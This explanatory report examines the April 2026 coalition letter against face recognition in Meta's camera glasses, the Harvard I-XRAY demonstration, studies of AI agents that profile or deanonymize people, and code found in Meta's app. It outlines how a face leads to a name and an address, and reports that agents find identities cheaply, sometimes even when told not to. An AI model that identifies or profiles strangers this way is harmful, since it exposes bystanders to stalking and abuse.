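# The April 2026 coalition letter against face recognition in Meta's glasses: the harms it cites and the evidence for them

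## The April 2026 letter to Meta and the glasses it concerns

Seventy-five organizations sent an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, on April 13, 2026. They asked him to abandon plans to add face recognition to the camera glasses that Meta sells under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. Face recognition software identifies people by comparing images of their faces with stored ones. The signatories included civil liberties groups, labor unions and organizations that work with survivors of domestic violence, sexual violence or stalking. They called the plan "a red line society must not cross".

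Meta had not released the feature when the signatories wrote the letter, so most of the harms in it are predictions. They drew their evidence largely from what people had already done with camera glasses that do not recognize faces, and from what had gone wrong with face recognition outside glasses. Only one of their examples, a student demonstration from 2024, combined camera glasses with face recognition.

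### What the glasses do

Meta makes the glasses with EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. From a few steps away they look much like ordinary glasses. The wearer can take photos and video with a camera in the frame and ask Meta's AI assistant questions. Neither the camera nor the assistant works until the wearer activates it. A small white light at the top right corner of the frame comes on during recording, and Meta describes it as the notice to bystanders, meaning anyone other than the wearer whom the camera captures. The glasses pair with the Meta AI phone app. In June 2026, Wired journalists found unreleased face recognition code in that app, as Horne (2026) reported in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*.

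EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) reports that the company sold more than seven million AI glasses in 2025. That was more than three times the previous year's number, according to heise online's *Meta sold seven million smart glasses*. The signatories cite the seven million in their first footnote because a feature delivered by software update could reach many wearers at once. Nobody has counted how many bystanders those wearers film.

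### How face recognition arrives at a name

The process has four steps. The software first detects a face by finding and cropping the part of the picture that contains it. A model then computes a faceprint from the crop, which is a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Engineers also call this list an embedding, the word used in Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*. Developers train the model to produce similar lists for photos of the same person and dissimilar lists for photos of different people.

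Next the software compares the new faceprint with a gallery, the set of stored faceprints that belong to people whose names it has. Call the new faceprint x and the stored ones g₁ to g_N. For each stored faceprint the software computes a similarity score s(x, gᵢ). A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space:

s(x, g) = (x · g) / (|x| |g|)

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. In the last step, the software finds the highest score in the gallery and returns that person's name if the score is above a threshold, t. Otherwise it returns nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that t is 0.6 and the three highest scores in a gallery of 500 people are 0.71, 0.38 and 0.35. The wearer sees the name of the person who scored 0.71. If the highest score had been 0.55, the wearer would have seen no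 name.

Often the person in front of the camera will not be in the gallery. The software should then return no match, and any name it returns is a false match, meaning that it has wrongly reported two faces as belonging to the same person. A lower threshold produces more false matches, and a higher one makes the software miss more people it should recognize. Searching the gallery also affects the privacy of people who are not in it, because the software has to compute a passer-by's faceprint to establish that they are missing. Even glasses that could name only the wearer's friends would have to process strangers' faces, though they could discard the result at once.

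The software can name only people whose faces are in its gallery. A phone that unlocks by recognizing its owner's face has only the owner in its gallery. Meta already uses face recognition on its platforms to confirm the identity of people who have lost access to their accounts and to check whether scammers are misusing images of public figures, but neither use lets one member of the public identify another by name.

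### What The New York Times reported in February

A New York Times story prompted the letter. On February 13, 2026, the paper reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to the glasses as soon as that year, citing four people involved in the plans. (The Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026) is a licensed reprint.) Meta called the feature NameTag internally, though the Times and the signatories spell it as two words. It would let wearers identify people and get information about them from the AI assistant.

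Meta was still exploring whom the glasses would identify, and two of the newspaper's sources described two possibilities. The glasses might recognize only people the wearer is already connected to on a Meta service, or they might also recognize people the wearer may not know but who have a public account on a Meta site such as Instagram. The choice of gallery makes a large difference, because the first would mostly supply names the wearer has known and perhaps forgotten, while the second would also name strangers. Two people familiar with the plans told the Times that NameTag would not be a universal tool for looking up anyone the wearer met. That assurance matters a good deal for people who have no public account, but it offers little protection to those who have one.

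Campaigners were angered by a passage in a May 2025 internal memo from Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes the glasses. The memo described a plan to launch in a "dynamic political environment", when the civil society groups expected to attack the company "would have their resources focused on other concerns". It also acknowledged "safety and privacy risks" and proposed offering the feature to people attending a conference for the blind before releasing it to the general public. Meta did not offer the feature to conference attendees in 2025.

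The strongest argument for the feature is that it would help blind people know who has entered a room. Mike Buckley, chief executive of Be My Eyes, an accessibility technology company, told the Times that he had talked with Meta about such glasses for a year, and called them "so important and powerful for this group of humans". Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, knew of no specific plan to offer the glasses at the group's July conference but would support one. Three people involved said Zuckerberg also had commercial reasons for wanting face recognition, which were to make the assistant more useful and to set the glasses apart from devices that competitors such as OpenAI were preparing.

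Meta considered adding face recognition to its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but decided against it because of technical difficulties and ethical concerns. By 2026 it was also developing glasses, known internally as "super sensing", whose cameras and sensors would run continuously to keep a record of the wearer's day. Face recognition would be a key part of these glasses, which could, for example, remind a wearer of a task when a colleague came into view. One person told the reporters that Zuckerberg had questioned whether the light should stay on in that mode.

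Meta responded in February that it was "still thinking through options" and that some products of this kind were already on the market. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state authorities to investigate on the day the story appeared. In March three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, wrote to Zuckerberg with questions about consent, bias testing and misuse. They asked for answers by April 6, according to Biometric Update's *Senators press Meta on facial recognition plans for smart glasses*. In its announcement, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) acknowledged that the technology might bring real benefits to blind and visually impaired users. The 75 organizations did not mention blind users in their letter a month later, and no organization of blind people signed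 it.

### The argument of the letter

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Massachusetts affiliate and the New York Civil Liberties Union organized the letter. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) published the full text, with twelve footnotes. The letter first warns of a danger to everyone, because face recognition would let anyone wearing the glasses "surveil and profile every person they encounter". People in public places mostly cannot name one another, and the signatories want to keep it that way. Someone who learns a stranger's name can use it to find other records. In the signatories' example, a stalker or scammer on the subway quickly learns the address, marital status, workplace, income and health information of the passenger in the next seat. To show that strangers can already do something like this, they cite Kashmir Hill's October 2024 New York Times article about two Harvard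 students who linked Ray-Ban glasses to a commercial face search engine and identified people on the Boston subway.

The phrase "every person they encounter" is broader than anything in the February story, which described a gallery of either connections or public accounts and ruled out a universal lookup. The letter does not discuss the difference between those two options. This leaves a gap in the argument about friends-only recognition, since glasses that can name only the wearer's existing contacts cannot be used to unmask a stranger. The groups' objection that there is "no way to obtain meaningful consent of all people impacted" holds up better, because glasses with even the smallest gallery would compute faceprints of people who never agreed to it.

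In the opening part of the letter, the signatories warn of harm to several kinds of people. Activists might identify and harass executives of oil, insurance or pharmaceutical firms. Politicians and their staff could no longer travel in relative anonymity. Opponents of abortion or IVF could wait outside a clinic and identify everyone coming and going. Police could use the glasses to get around the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts searches. The signatories provide no footnote for any of these four claims.

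The coalition thinks the danger is greater for some people, including women, girls and immigrants. It cites three news reports on women and girls. Tatum Hunter reported in The Washington Post (August 2025) on teenage girls frightened by classmates who wear the glasses at school. Sophie Tanno and Ivana Scatola reported for CNN (February 2026) on men who film women covertly and post the videos. Nicole Wootton-Cane reported in The Independent (February 2026) on advocates' warnings that abusers would use face recognition to find their victims. On immigrants, the coalition cites Jason Koebler's report for 404 Media, a technology news site, about a US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) agent who wore Meta glasses to a raid in Los Angeles in 2025. The coalition argues that if the glasses could recognize faces, agents could use them to automatically target Latino, Asian and Black immigrants, and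 to watch protesters and critics of the government.

The signatories fear that face recognition would expose LGBTQ+ people. They summarize figures from GLAAD, an LGBTQ+ advocacy group, as showing a sharp increase in hate incidents in 2024, with at least 84 injuries and 10 deaths. They say that people of color and visible religious minorities face similar threats. They also see a danger to speech, because activists, officials and employees of controversial businesses would have to assume that strangers were cataloguing what they do in public.

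The groups also write that Black, Brown, Asian and Indigenous people face an added risk because the software makes more mistakes about some faces than others. They cite a 2019 test report by Patrick Grother and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, and a 2021 article by the philosopher Michael Gentzel on false arrests. This item differs in kind from the rest of the list because the harm comes from a wrong match, whereas a survivor in hiding is harmed by a correct one. Better engineering would reduce the harm from wrong matches but, if anything, worsen the harm from correct ones, which helps to explain why the signatories do not ask for a more accurate product.

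The signatories next call Meta's plan in the Reality Labs memo, which they cite from Emma Roth's article in The Verge, "vile behavior". They note that Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in 2021. Pesenti (2021), then Meta's vice president of artificial intelligence, announced the shutdown in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* and promised to delete the faceprints of more than a billion people. The letter quotes his phrase "growing societal concerns". Pesenti had weighed these concerns against the "positive use cases" and added that regulators had not yet provided clear rules. The signatories argue that the concerns have grown since then and that the rules still do not exist, partly because technology companies lobbied against them.

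The signatories also cite Meta's payments of over $2 billion in settlements over biometric data and $5 billion to the FTC. The sums are accurate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that signed the letter, lists them as $5 billion in the FTC settlement of July 2019, $650 million to Illinois consumers in March 2021 and $1.4 billion to Texas in July 2024. Confusing face recognition settings were one of several allegations in the FTC case. Under that settlement Meta agreed to review new products for privacy risks, and the signatories write that in January 2025 it "dismantled that process". The Times, their source, reported only that Meta "relaxed" the process by giving its privacy teams less influence over releases and limiting how long a review can take. The reporters had a recording in which Andie Millan, a director of risk review in Reality Labs, told colleagues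 that the changes would "push the bounds" of the agreement. Biometric Update's *Meta urged to halt facial recognition glasses rollout, disclose law enforcement ties* adds that Meta laid off more than 100 employees in the restructuring and replaced most manual reviews with automated systems.

The signatories therefore conclude, near the top of the letter, that the problem "cannot be resolved through product design changes, opt-out mechanisms, or incremental safeguards". This is why they use the phrase "red line", and it makes their position much stricter than a call for safeguards.

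### The demands and the signatories

The letter ends with six demands. Its signatories ask Meta to:

1. keep face recognition, NameTag included, out of its Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses and out of "any other Meta wearable device or product";
2. disclose every instance it knows of in which someone used its wearables in stalking, harassment, or domestic or sexual violence, and explain what it did in response;
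3. disclose past and current discussions with law enforcement agencies, including CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), about agents' use of its wearables or about handing over data from them;
4. disclose any internal deliberations or plans to engage with those agencies about wearables;
5. consult civil society, affected communities and independent privacy experts before any decision to build biometric identification into consumer devices;
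6. stop opposing privacy laws that would require it to get users' explicit consent before collecting or processing biometric data.

The requests for disclosure concern glasses that Meta already sells, so Meta could meet them whatever it decides about NameTag. They are also the demands most likely to produce evidence, since Meta is better placed than any outsider to know how many complaints it has received of stalking with its glasses. The request for consultation reads as a fallback in case Meta refuses the first demand, because a company that had promised never to release face recognition on a wearable would have little left to consult anyone about. The demand about legislation is odd because a law on users' consent would protect users, whereas the letter is mostly about bystanders.

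Eleven of the letter's 75 signatories are ACLU bodies, counting the New York affiliate. Digital rights groups such as EFF, EPIC, Access Now and Fight for the Future also signed, as did consumer groups such as Public Citizen. Jane Doe Inc. and the New York State Coalition Against Domestic Violence work against domestic and sexual violence. Reproductive Equity Now and the Planned Parenthood Advocacy Fund of Massachusetts advocate for reproductive rights, and Equality New York, MassEquality and the Massachusetts Transgender Political Coalition advocate for LGBTQ+ people. Other signatories include unions (the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, the Boston Teachers Union), immigrant groups (Comunidades Sin Fronteras CT), civil rights organizations (the NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund), children's advocates, and two groups that campaign to decriminalize sex work. About a dozen signatories are local to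 Massachusetts. The organizers sent copies to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, and Francesco Milleri, the chief executive of EssilorLuxottica.

### The other letter, from March

Two weeks earlier, a different coalition sent a letter about the same glasses, and the two are easy to confuse. The Consumer Federation of America and UltraViolet Action, a women's rights group, led the earlier letter, which has 64 signatures (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). They sent it on March 31 to Meta, EssilorLuxottica, the White House, the FTC, the Department of Justice, several state attorneys general and the leaders of congressional committees, a much longer list of recipients than the April letter's (Consumer Federation of America, *Meta Rayban Letter*, 2026). Thirteen organizations signed both letters under the same name, including EPIC, Public Citizen and the National Organization for Women.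 The ACLU and EFF signed only the April letter. EPIC (2026) also describes the letters as separate.

The March letter is short, and its signatories ask only that Meta reverse course. They focus more on the glasses as they are now. They call the recording light "barely noticeable" and easy to disable, and they object that human moderators and data labelers may see what the glasses record. They also warn that face recognition would help "scammers, blackmailers, stalkers, child abusers, and authoritarian regimes".

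The word "blackmailers" comes from that sentence. The April letter mentions stalkers, scammers, abusers and sexual harassers, but not blackmail. It also doesn't use the word "predators", which comes from the headline of a news article about the letter. The letter offers no evidence on whether wearers have demanded money from people they filmed.

### Meta's answers

Meta replied through the press on the day of the letter. Engadget's *Meta warned by dozens of organizations* quotes a spokesperson's statement to the technology site: "Our competitors offer this type of facial recognition product, we do not." The spokesperson did not name the competitors, and added that if Meta ever released such a feature, it would first take "a very thoughtful approach."

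The first half of Meta's reply makes a fair point about consistency, since the signatories addressed only Meta while other companies, if Meta is right, already sell the technology the signatories fear. It answers the argument about scale less well, because the groups are worried about face recognition in a product that sells by the million. The second half leaves the decision open. Meta neither denied that it was working on the feature nor agreed to any of the six demands.

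The signatories ended the letter by asking Meta for a written response. Meta does not appear to have given one publicly, and the ACLU of Massachusetts's announcement of the letter does not link to one. Meta may have replied privately, although the campaign would have had good reason to publish a reply.

Meta has since commented through statements to journalists. After Wired's discovery in June, Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels told SFGATE that the feature was unavailable to consumers and that the company was still exploring the technology, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses*. Tech Newsday's *Meta faces backlash after facial recognition code found in smart glasses app* (2026) reports that Meta also said it had made no final decision and was not building a central face recognition database. Within days Meta removed the code from the app,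 which Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *VICTORY*, celebrated on EFF's website as a response to public outcry. Removing the code fell short of the public renunciation the groups had asked for. In July Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said in an interview that the company was exploring several uses of face recognition in the glasses, including helping people with impaired vision (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). Senators Wyden and Markey wrote to Zuckerberg again in October, this time about the camera glasses and the incidents around them, and asked for an answer by November 25 (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*).

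### The claims and their footnotes

The April letter's main claims appear below in their original order, except that those without a footnote come last.

| Claim in the letter | Evidence in the footnotes |
|---|---|
| Millions of people already own the glasses | EssilorLuxottica's sales figure for 2025 |
| Wearers can identify strangers in public | The New York Times, October 2024, on the Harvard students |
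| The glasses already frighten girls at school | The Washington Post, August 2025 |
| Men already use them to film women covertly | CNN, February 2026 |
| Abusers would use recognition to locate and track victims | The Independent, February 2026, quoting advocates' warnings |
| Immigration agents could use recognition to target immigrants and watch critics | 404 Media, August 2025, on a CBP agent wearing the glasses at a raid |
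| Exposure would endanger LGBTQ+ people | GLAAD's count of hate incidents in 2024 |
| The software misidentifies Black and East Asian faces more often, and police have made false arrests | NIST's tests of 2019; Gentzel's article of 2021 |
| Meta meant to launch while its critics were busy | The Verge, February 2026, on the Reality Labs memo |
| Meta gave up face recognition once before, over societal concerns | Pesenti's announcement of 2021 |
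| Meta has weakened its privacy reviews | The New York Times, February 2026 |
| Wearers could identify clinic patients, executives and politicians; police could sidestep the Fourth Amendment | None |

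## How two Harvard students linked strangers' faces to personal data

AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio were in their third year at Harvard when they built I-XRAY, the system that the letter's signatories cite as proof that wearers can identify strangers. They posted a video of it in September 2024. In one scene Nguyen, wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses, walks up to a man waiting for a train near Harvard Square and asks whether he is the person who works on minorities in India. The man, Kashif Hoda, worked in biotechnology but had written about marginalized communities in India when he was a journalist. He shook Nguyen's hand and caught his train. A month later a friend told him that he was in a viral video, according to *The glasses that know your name* (The Star, 2024), a licensed reprint of the New York Times article in the letter's footnote.

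### From a face to an address

Nguyen and Ardayfio wrote code that connected services anyone could already use. The glasses can stream live video to Instagram, so the students ran a program on a computer that scanned the stream for faces. When the program found one, it uploaded a screenshot to PimEyes, a face search engine based in the country of Georgia.

A face search engine is a website that takes a photo of a face and returns web pages showing the same face. The company that runs it collects images from public pages, computes a faceprint for every face in them and stores each faceprint with the address of its page rather than a person's name. A search might return a staff directory, a local news story and a wedding photographer's album. MacRumors' *Students Add Facial Recognition to Meta Smart Glasses to Identify Strangers* (2024) reports that PimEyes responded to the video by saying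 its engine is "not designed to identify individuals, either directly or indirectly". That is true in the narrow sense that the engine supplies links and the user has to find the name.

In I-XRAY, the students' program collected the text of the pages, and a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, worked out who was in the picture and what that person did for a living. This can be difficult because a page with a photo of five people may contain a dozen names, and the right one may only become clear when it turns up again on another page. Before language models, somebody would have had to read the pages. Nguyen and Ardayfio (2024) wrote in *I-XRAY*, the document that accompanied the video, that the language model made their system unique because it let the whole process run without a person. Nguyen called language models "the piece that unlocks the rest of the pipeline" in an interview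 for NBC10 Boston's *Harvard students show how smart glasses can be used*.

The program then looked up the name on a people-search site, which sells or shows people's addresses, phone numbers and relatives. Such sites gather voter registrations, property deeds and other public records, add what they can find or buy elsewhere, and merge the records that seem to concern the same person. The result appeared in an app on the wearer's phone. The students' document also described using data leaked in corporate breaches to find part of a person's Social Security number from their phone number.

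The chain works because each service returns what the next one needs. A face leads to web pages, the pages to a name, and the name to an address. No single company has to hold the whole profile, and each can say, with some justification, that it did only a small part of the job. The coding took four days, and the tools were cheap. Reason's *Glasses Equipped with Facial Recognition Are in Our Future* put the price of the glasses at $300 and a basic subscription to the face search engine at $30 a month.

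### How often it worked

The students gave no success rates in their document, but they told the Times that the process took a minute and a half and worked on about a third of the people they tested. In the video, by contrast, the system seems to work immediately and on everyone.

Nobody has published how many people the pair tried to identify, so the total behind the one-third figure is unknown. MacRumors reported that they identified dozens of Harvard students without the students' knowledge, and the video shows them identifying two strangers at the station. Nobody has reported how often the system produced a wrong name or why it failed on the other two-thirds. Some of those people may have had no photos on the open web, some screenshots may have been too poor to match, and the model may sometimes have failed to determine a name.

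The figure is hard to apply to anyone else without those details. Students at a famous university probably appear in more online photos than most people. Hoda had worked in journalism, and the woman in the other station scene had ties to a local foundation that the system could find, so both had left a public record of their work. I-XRAY could not identify a passenger whose face appeared nowhere on the open web.

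The students told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that recognition would take ten seconds if they controlled the camera feed or had the kind of database a company like Meta holds (*Are face-scanning smart glasses a problem or prophecy?*). They had no way to test that estimate. Their process took 90 seconds, so the signatories' phrase "in real time" overstates its speed, although the delay hardly matters on a subway, where people often sit next to each other for much longer.

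Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied in 2024 that the students' method "would work with any camera, phone or recording device", and that the glasses at least have a light to show that they are recording. Nguyen and Ardayfio agreed with the first point, writing that I-XRAY would be just as dangerous without smart glasses because a hidden camera or a discreet phone picture would do. This is right about the software, but pointing a phone at a stranger's face is odd, and the stranger may object. Hoda, by contrast, gave directions to a man in recording glasses and did not notice the light. 404 Media's *Well, Well, Well* also pointed out that Meta's reply looked worse after news that the company was itself working on face recognition for the glasses.

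### The code they kept and the advice they gave

Nguyen and Ardayfio did not release their code, because they recognized that people could misuse it. *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* (Henkel and Kremer, 2024), an article in Harvard's student newspaper, reported that they took a month to decide whether to post even the video. They decided that far fewer people would abuse such tools than would learn from the video that the tools existed. Almost nobody they had spoken to beforehand had heard of PimEyes. Their document, *I-XRAY*, at first named the services they had used, but they withheld the list from a later version "for reasons of public security and privacy".

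PimEyes's director, Giorgi Gobronidze, said that the students had "unintentionally provided a blueprint" for malicious people, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’*. The company banned two accounts and investigated six more. Gobronidze was somewhat reassured that PimEyes does not let outside programs connect to its service directly, since anyone copying the project on a large scale would need such a connection. But he also said that other engines were 20 to 35 percent more accurate than his, so a ban by PimEyes may not stop a determined imitator. Not having the students' code wouldn't stop one either, if two undergraduates could write it in four days.

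The students advised people to ask the main face search engines to exclude their faces, which the engines do for free, and to ask people-search sites to delete their entries. To guard against misuse of leaked Social Security numbers, they recommended freezing one's credit and adding a second login step to important accounts. Their document was too optimistic in promising that removal would make the technology "immediately" ineffective. The students added a note about reports that people could not remove their entries from one of the people-search sites. Henkel and Kremer reported that privacy experts doubted anyone could disappear completely from face search, and the students conceded that new engines might appear that did not let people opt out. They had removed their own home addresses from the people-search sites but had not tried to make their faces unsearchable.

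Removing the address is probably the more useful of the two steps, since it also protects against someone who learned the name another way. But both require the bystander to know that the services exist, find them all and keep checking.

### Webcam photos at Carnegie Mellon

Alessandro Acquisti, Ralph Gross and Fred Stutzman had put names to strangers' faces at Carnegie Mellon University years before 2024. They presented the results in 2011 and published them as *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* in 2014. They asked students on a campus to sit for webcam photos and fill in a questionnaire. While each volunteer answered, ordinary face recognition software compared the photos with pictures from the Facebook profiles of people at the same college. The last page of the questionnaire showed the most likely matches and asked which of them, if any, were pictures of the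 volunteer.

The software correctly identified about 31 percent of the 93 volunteers, in less than three seconds on average. The team also compared photos from a dating site, where members used pseudonyms, with Facebook profiles from the same city, and could identify roughly one member in ten. Using details from Facebook profiles, they then predicted the first five digits of Social Security numbers and got them right within four attempts for about 27 percent of the people they tested.

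The Carnegie Mellon result is better evidence than I-XRAY's "about a third", though the two rates are similar, because the team reported how many people they tried and the volunteers confirmed the matches. But the team had an easier task, since most of the volunteers were likely to be in a gallery drawn from their own college. Nguyen and Ardayfio had to search the open web for people who could have been anyone.

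Google and Facebook, which owned the largest collections of named faces, both built tools that could put a name to any face but withheld them as too dangerous, according to NBC10 Boston, which cites earlier Times reporting. I-XRAY showed that outsiders could assemble much of the same capability themselves once other companies were selling face search.

### What AI agents have added

I-XRAY used a language model for one step of its process. Researchers have since tested agents, which are language models that run their own web searches, read the results and decide what to look for next. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that could take over after face recognition, since it starts with little more than a person's full name and affiliation. It assembled a profile within ten minutes for less than three dollars, and more than 90 percent of the facts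 were accurate. The team reports that it outperformed human analysts.

Some of those facts don't appear on any web page. Chen and colleagues distinguish facts an agent can look up, such as an email address, from those it infers from context and those it can learn only by combining sources. In one of their examples, someone posts a conference's message accepting their first paper, with the identifying details masked, and separately mentions good food near campus. The post shows which city it came from, the city has one university, and the conference publishes its list of accepted papers. An agent can combine these facts to work out the person's name.

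Contact details are easier to collect. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in cybersecurity, describes a 2025 system by Kim and colleagues that gathered personal details for fraudulent emails. The survey reports that the system was 95.9 percent accurate for email addresses and 71.4 percent accurate for phone numbers.

Agents can also recover concealed names. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn, removed the direct identifiers and asked an agent to identify them. It named 226 (67 percent) correctly and 25 wrongly, and each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers warn that these people were easier to find than most because they had never tried to hide. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used 822 invented interviews,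 each based on the public details of a real person who had once answered questions on Reddit under their own name. The five best of 15 model set-ups identified 47 to 48 percent of those people.

None of these teams started with a face, so their results cover only the later steps of the process. They suggest that a system like I-XRAY would now find more from a name than the students did, because an agent can follow up whatever it finds instead of making one fixed lookup. Lermen and colleagues argue that the main change is the cost, since a skilled investigator could have used the same clues. The lower cost matters less to someone with a determined stalker, who might always have spent a weekend on the search, than to people in whom the wearer has only a passing interest. Someone who would never hire an investigator to profile a whole subway car might do it out of curiosity at three dollars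 a person.

AI companies can tell their models not to identify people, with mixed results. When Wen and Li gave an agent privacy instructions, its accuracy on the cases they tested fell from 75.1 to 21.6 percent. But in 37 percent of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it during its search.

### The passenger in the next seat

In the letter's subway example, as published by the ACLU of Massachusetts, a stranger could "conceivably" learn a person's name and "their address, marital status, social media profiles, workplace, income, hobbies, health information, and habits". The preceding sentence refers to the data that Meta and other technology companies hold on most Americans, so the signatories were imagining more than a repeat of I-XRAY, the only demonstration they cite.

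The address is the best supported item. In the United States, a name often leads to a home address through a people-search site, and the students' system did this lookup automatically. A common name makes the search harder because the site will list many people who share it. The wearer may be able to narrow the list by estimating the passenger's age and guessing that they live nearby. The pages that supplied the name may also mention a town or an employer. An entry can be years out of date, which could put whoever lives there now at risk.

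Workplace and social media profiles are often easier to find than an address because many people publish both under their own names. I-XRAY also used a language model to look for an occupation. Marital status is less certain. A wearer might guess at a spouse from the relatives listed on people-search sites, and wedding pages or old announcements may confirm it. Information about hobbies and habits depends almost entirely on what the person or their friends have posted. Race results are usually public, for example, but a weekly visit to the same bar may not appear anywhere online.

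A person's name doesn't usually lead to their income. American tax returns are confidential, and there is no general public register of earnings. The main exception is public employees, whose salaries many states and cities publish by name. For everyone else, the wearer has to estimate. An address leads to property records and the value of a house, and a job title suggests a range of pay. Wen and Li cite earlier research that found language models could infer income from what people write online. A rough estimate may be enough for a scammer choosing a victim, but most readers would take "learning someone's income" to mean more than that, and nothing in the reports on I-XRAY suggests that the students obtained anyone's actual income.

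Health information is the weakest item on the list. Medical records are not public, and no people-search site can lawfully look up a passenger's diagnosis in a hospital's files. A name can lead to health information that somebody has already put online, such as a fundraising page for an operation, an interview about living with diabetes or a post in a support group. Chen and colleagues refer to incidents in which language models inferred people's health status without any explicit identifier. A search on most passengers' names would probably turn up nothing about their health.

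People often discuss illness online under pseudonyms, which complicates that answer. Lermen and colleagues tested whether software could match such accounts to known people, a task they compare to a stalker looking for a victim's accounts. When their system linked Hacker News accounts with LinkedIn profiles, it found 45.1 percent of the true pairs, and 99 percent of its matches were correct. An older method that did not use language models found 0.1 percent. The test favored the system because every person it searched for had a match among the candidates. The same method applied to a health forum would expose things that no search on a name could find, but the researchers did not try it on one.

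Meta may also have a fair idea of people's income and illnesses from its own records of what they read, buy and click on. The Times did not report that the glasses' assistant would reveal those records. If the assistant did, everything on the signatories' list would be realistic. Without the records, the demonstration and the newer research are good evidence that a wearer could learn a stranger's address, workplace and social media profiles. They also suggest that a wearer could learn marital status and hobbies in many cases, but income and health information only for people who have left clues.

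### A name from a Meta account

NameTag would take names from Meta accounts instead of the open web, but a wearer could still enter those names into a people-search site to find personal data.

If Meta chose the version that covers public accounts, its glasses would match faces to names better than the students could. The photos in Meta's gallery would already be linked to accounts, most of them with names, so the wearer would not need a face search engine, or a language model to read its results. The gallery would also include people whom I-XRAY was likely to miss, because PimEyes says it does not index social media. The wearer would not have to pay a search engine's monthly fee or risk having it ban their account. The closest precedent is the Carnegie Mellon experiment, which used photos from a single college's Facebook network and the software of 2011.

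Even some people with public accounts would escape identification. Instagram does not require real names, and a wearer who learned only that a passenger calls herself "sunflower_88" could not look her up on a people-search site. Her posts might still reveal who she is, since Lermen and colleagues' agents worked out who was behind accounts.

In the version limited to connections, whom the glasses could identify would depend on what Meta counted as a connection. Anyone can follow a public Instagram account without the owner's approval, so if following were enough, wearers could add people they had never met to their galleries.

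If Meta forbade its assistant to search for addresses, the wearer would still have the name on the glasses but would need to type it into a phone to find the address.

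## The face recognition code found in Meta's app

When the coalition wrote to Zuckerberg in April, outsiders knew about NameTag only from the documents and unnamed sources behind the Times story, but much of the software was already on people's phones. On June 4, 2026, WIRED reported that the Meta AI phone app contained a face recognition system that users could not turn on. The magazine found NameTag code in versions of the app from as early as January 2026, and the core components by May. At least one summary wrongly dates the components to 2024. Meta had been building the system since early 2025, partly with face recognition software licensed from another company.

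More than 50 million phones had the app, according to WIRED. Fewer people could have used the feature, because Meta AI is also the company's chatbot app and most people who have it probably don't own the glasses.

Two outside researchers checked the findings. Cooper Quintin, of EFF's Threat Lab, used static analysis, which means reading a program's code without running it, to confirm that the components were in the app. This method can show what a program could do, but not what Meta's servers would send it once it was running. The other researcher, who goes by Buchodi, reviewed the code at WIRED's request and also ran part of it.

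### From a picture to a notice

The glasses would take the picture, and the phone would run three models on it in turn. The first detects any faces. The second aligns each face, which usually means finding the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotating and scaling the image of the face to put them in standard positions. Without alignment, the same face might produce very different faceprints when tilted and when upright. The third model encodes the aligned face as a faceprint.

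NameTag's faceprints contain 2,048 numbers, several times the typical count, though a longer faceprint is not necessarily more accurate. The model learns in training what the numbers encode, and no single number need correspond to a simple measurement such as the distance between the eyes. EFF's description of the numbers as representing the positions of a person's facial features is therefore a little misleading.

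The app would then compare the new faceprint with a gallery on the phone, using cosine similarity, a score based on the angle between two faceprints treated as arrows. Suppose the gallery contains Ana and Ben, with invented three-number faceprints of (2, 2, 1) for Ana and (1, −2, 2) for Ben. The camera captures a face that the model encodes as (2, 1, 2).

To find the score, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the results and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the new face that is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and Ana's and Ben's arrows also have length 3. The scores are:

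s(new face, Ana) = (2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1) / (3×3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

s(new face, Ben) = (2×1 + 1×(−2) + 2×2) / (3×3) = 4/9 ≈ 0.44

The new arrow is about 27 degrees from Ana's and 64 degrees from Ben's. With a threshold of 0.6, the software reports Ana. Only the direction of the arrows affects the scores. If the model had produced (4, 2, 4) instead, the arrow would be twice as long, but both scores would be the same.

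Now suppose a stranger with the faceprint (2, −2, −1) walks past. The stranger scores −0.11 against Ana and 0.44 against Ben. Neither score reaches 0.6, so the software reports no match.

Three numbers would be far too few. Two arrows pointing in random directions in three dimensions score above 0.6 one time in five, so the software would often mistake strangers for friends. With 2,048 numbers, two random arrows nearly always score between -0.1 and 0.1. Faceprints are not random, and two sisters will score much higher than two unrelated people, but the longer list makes it much easier for the model to tell people apart.

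If the app found a match, the wearer would get a notice reading "Person recognized". Otherwise, the app would save the cropped image and the faceprint to a folder called "pending".

### The test with Michel Foucault's photo

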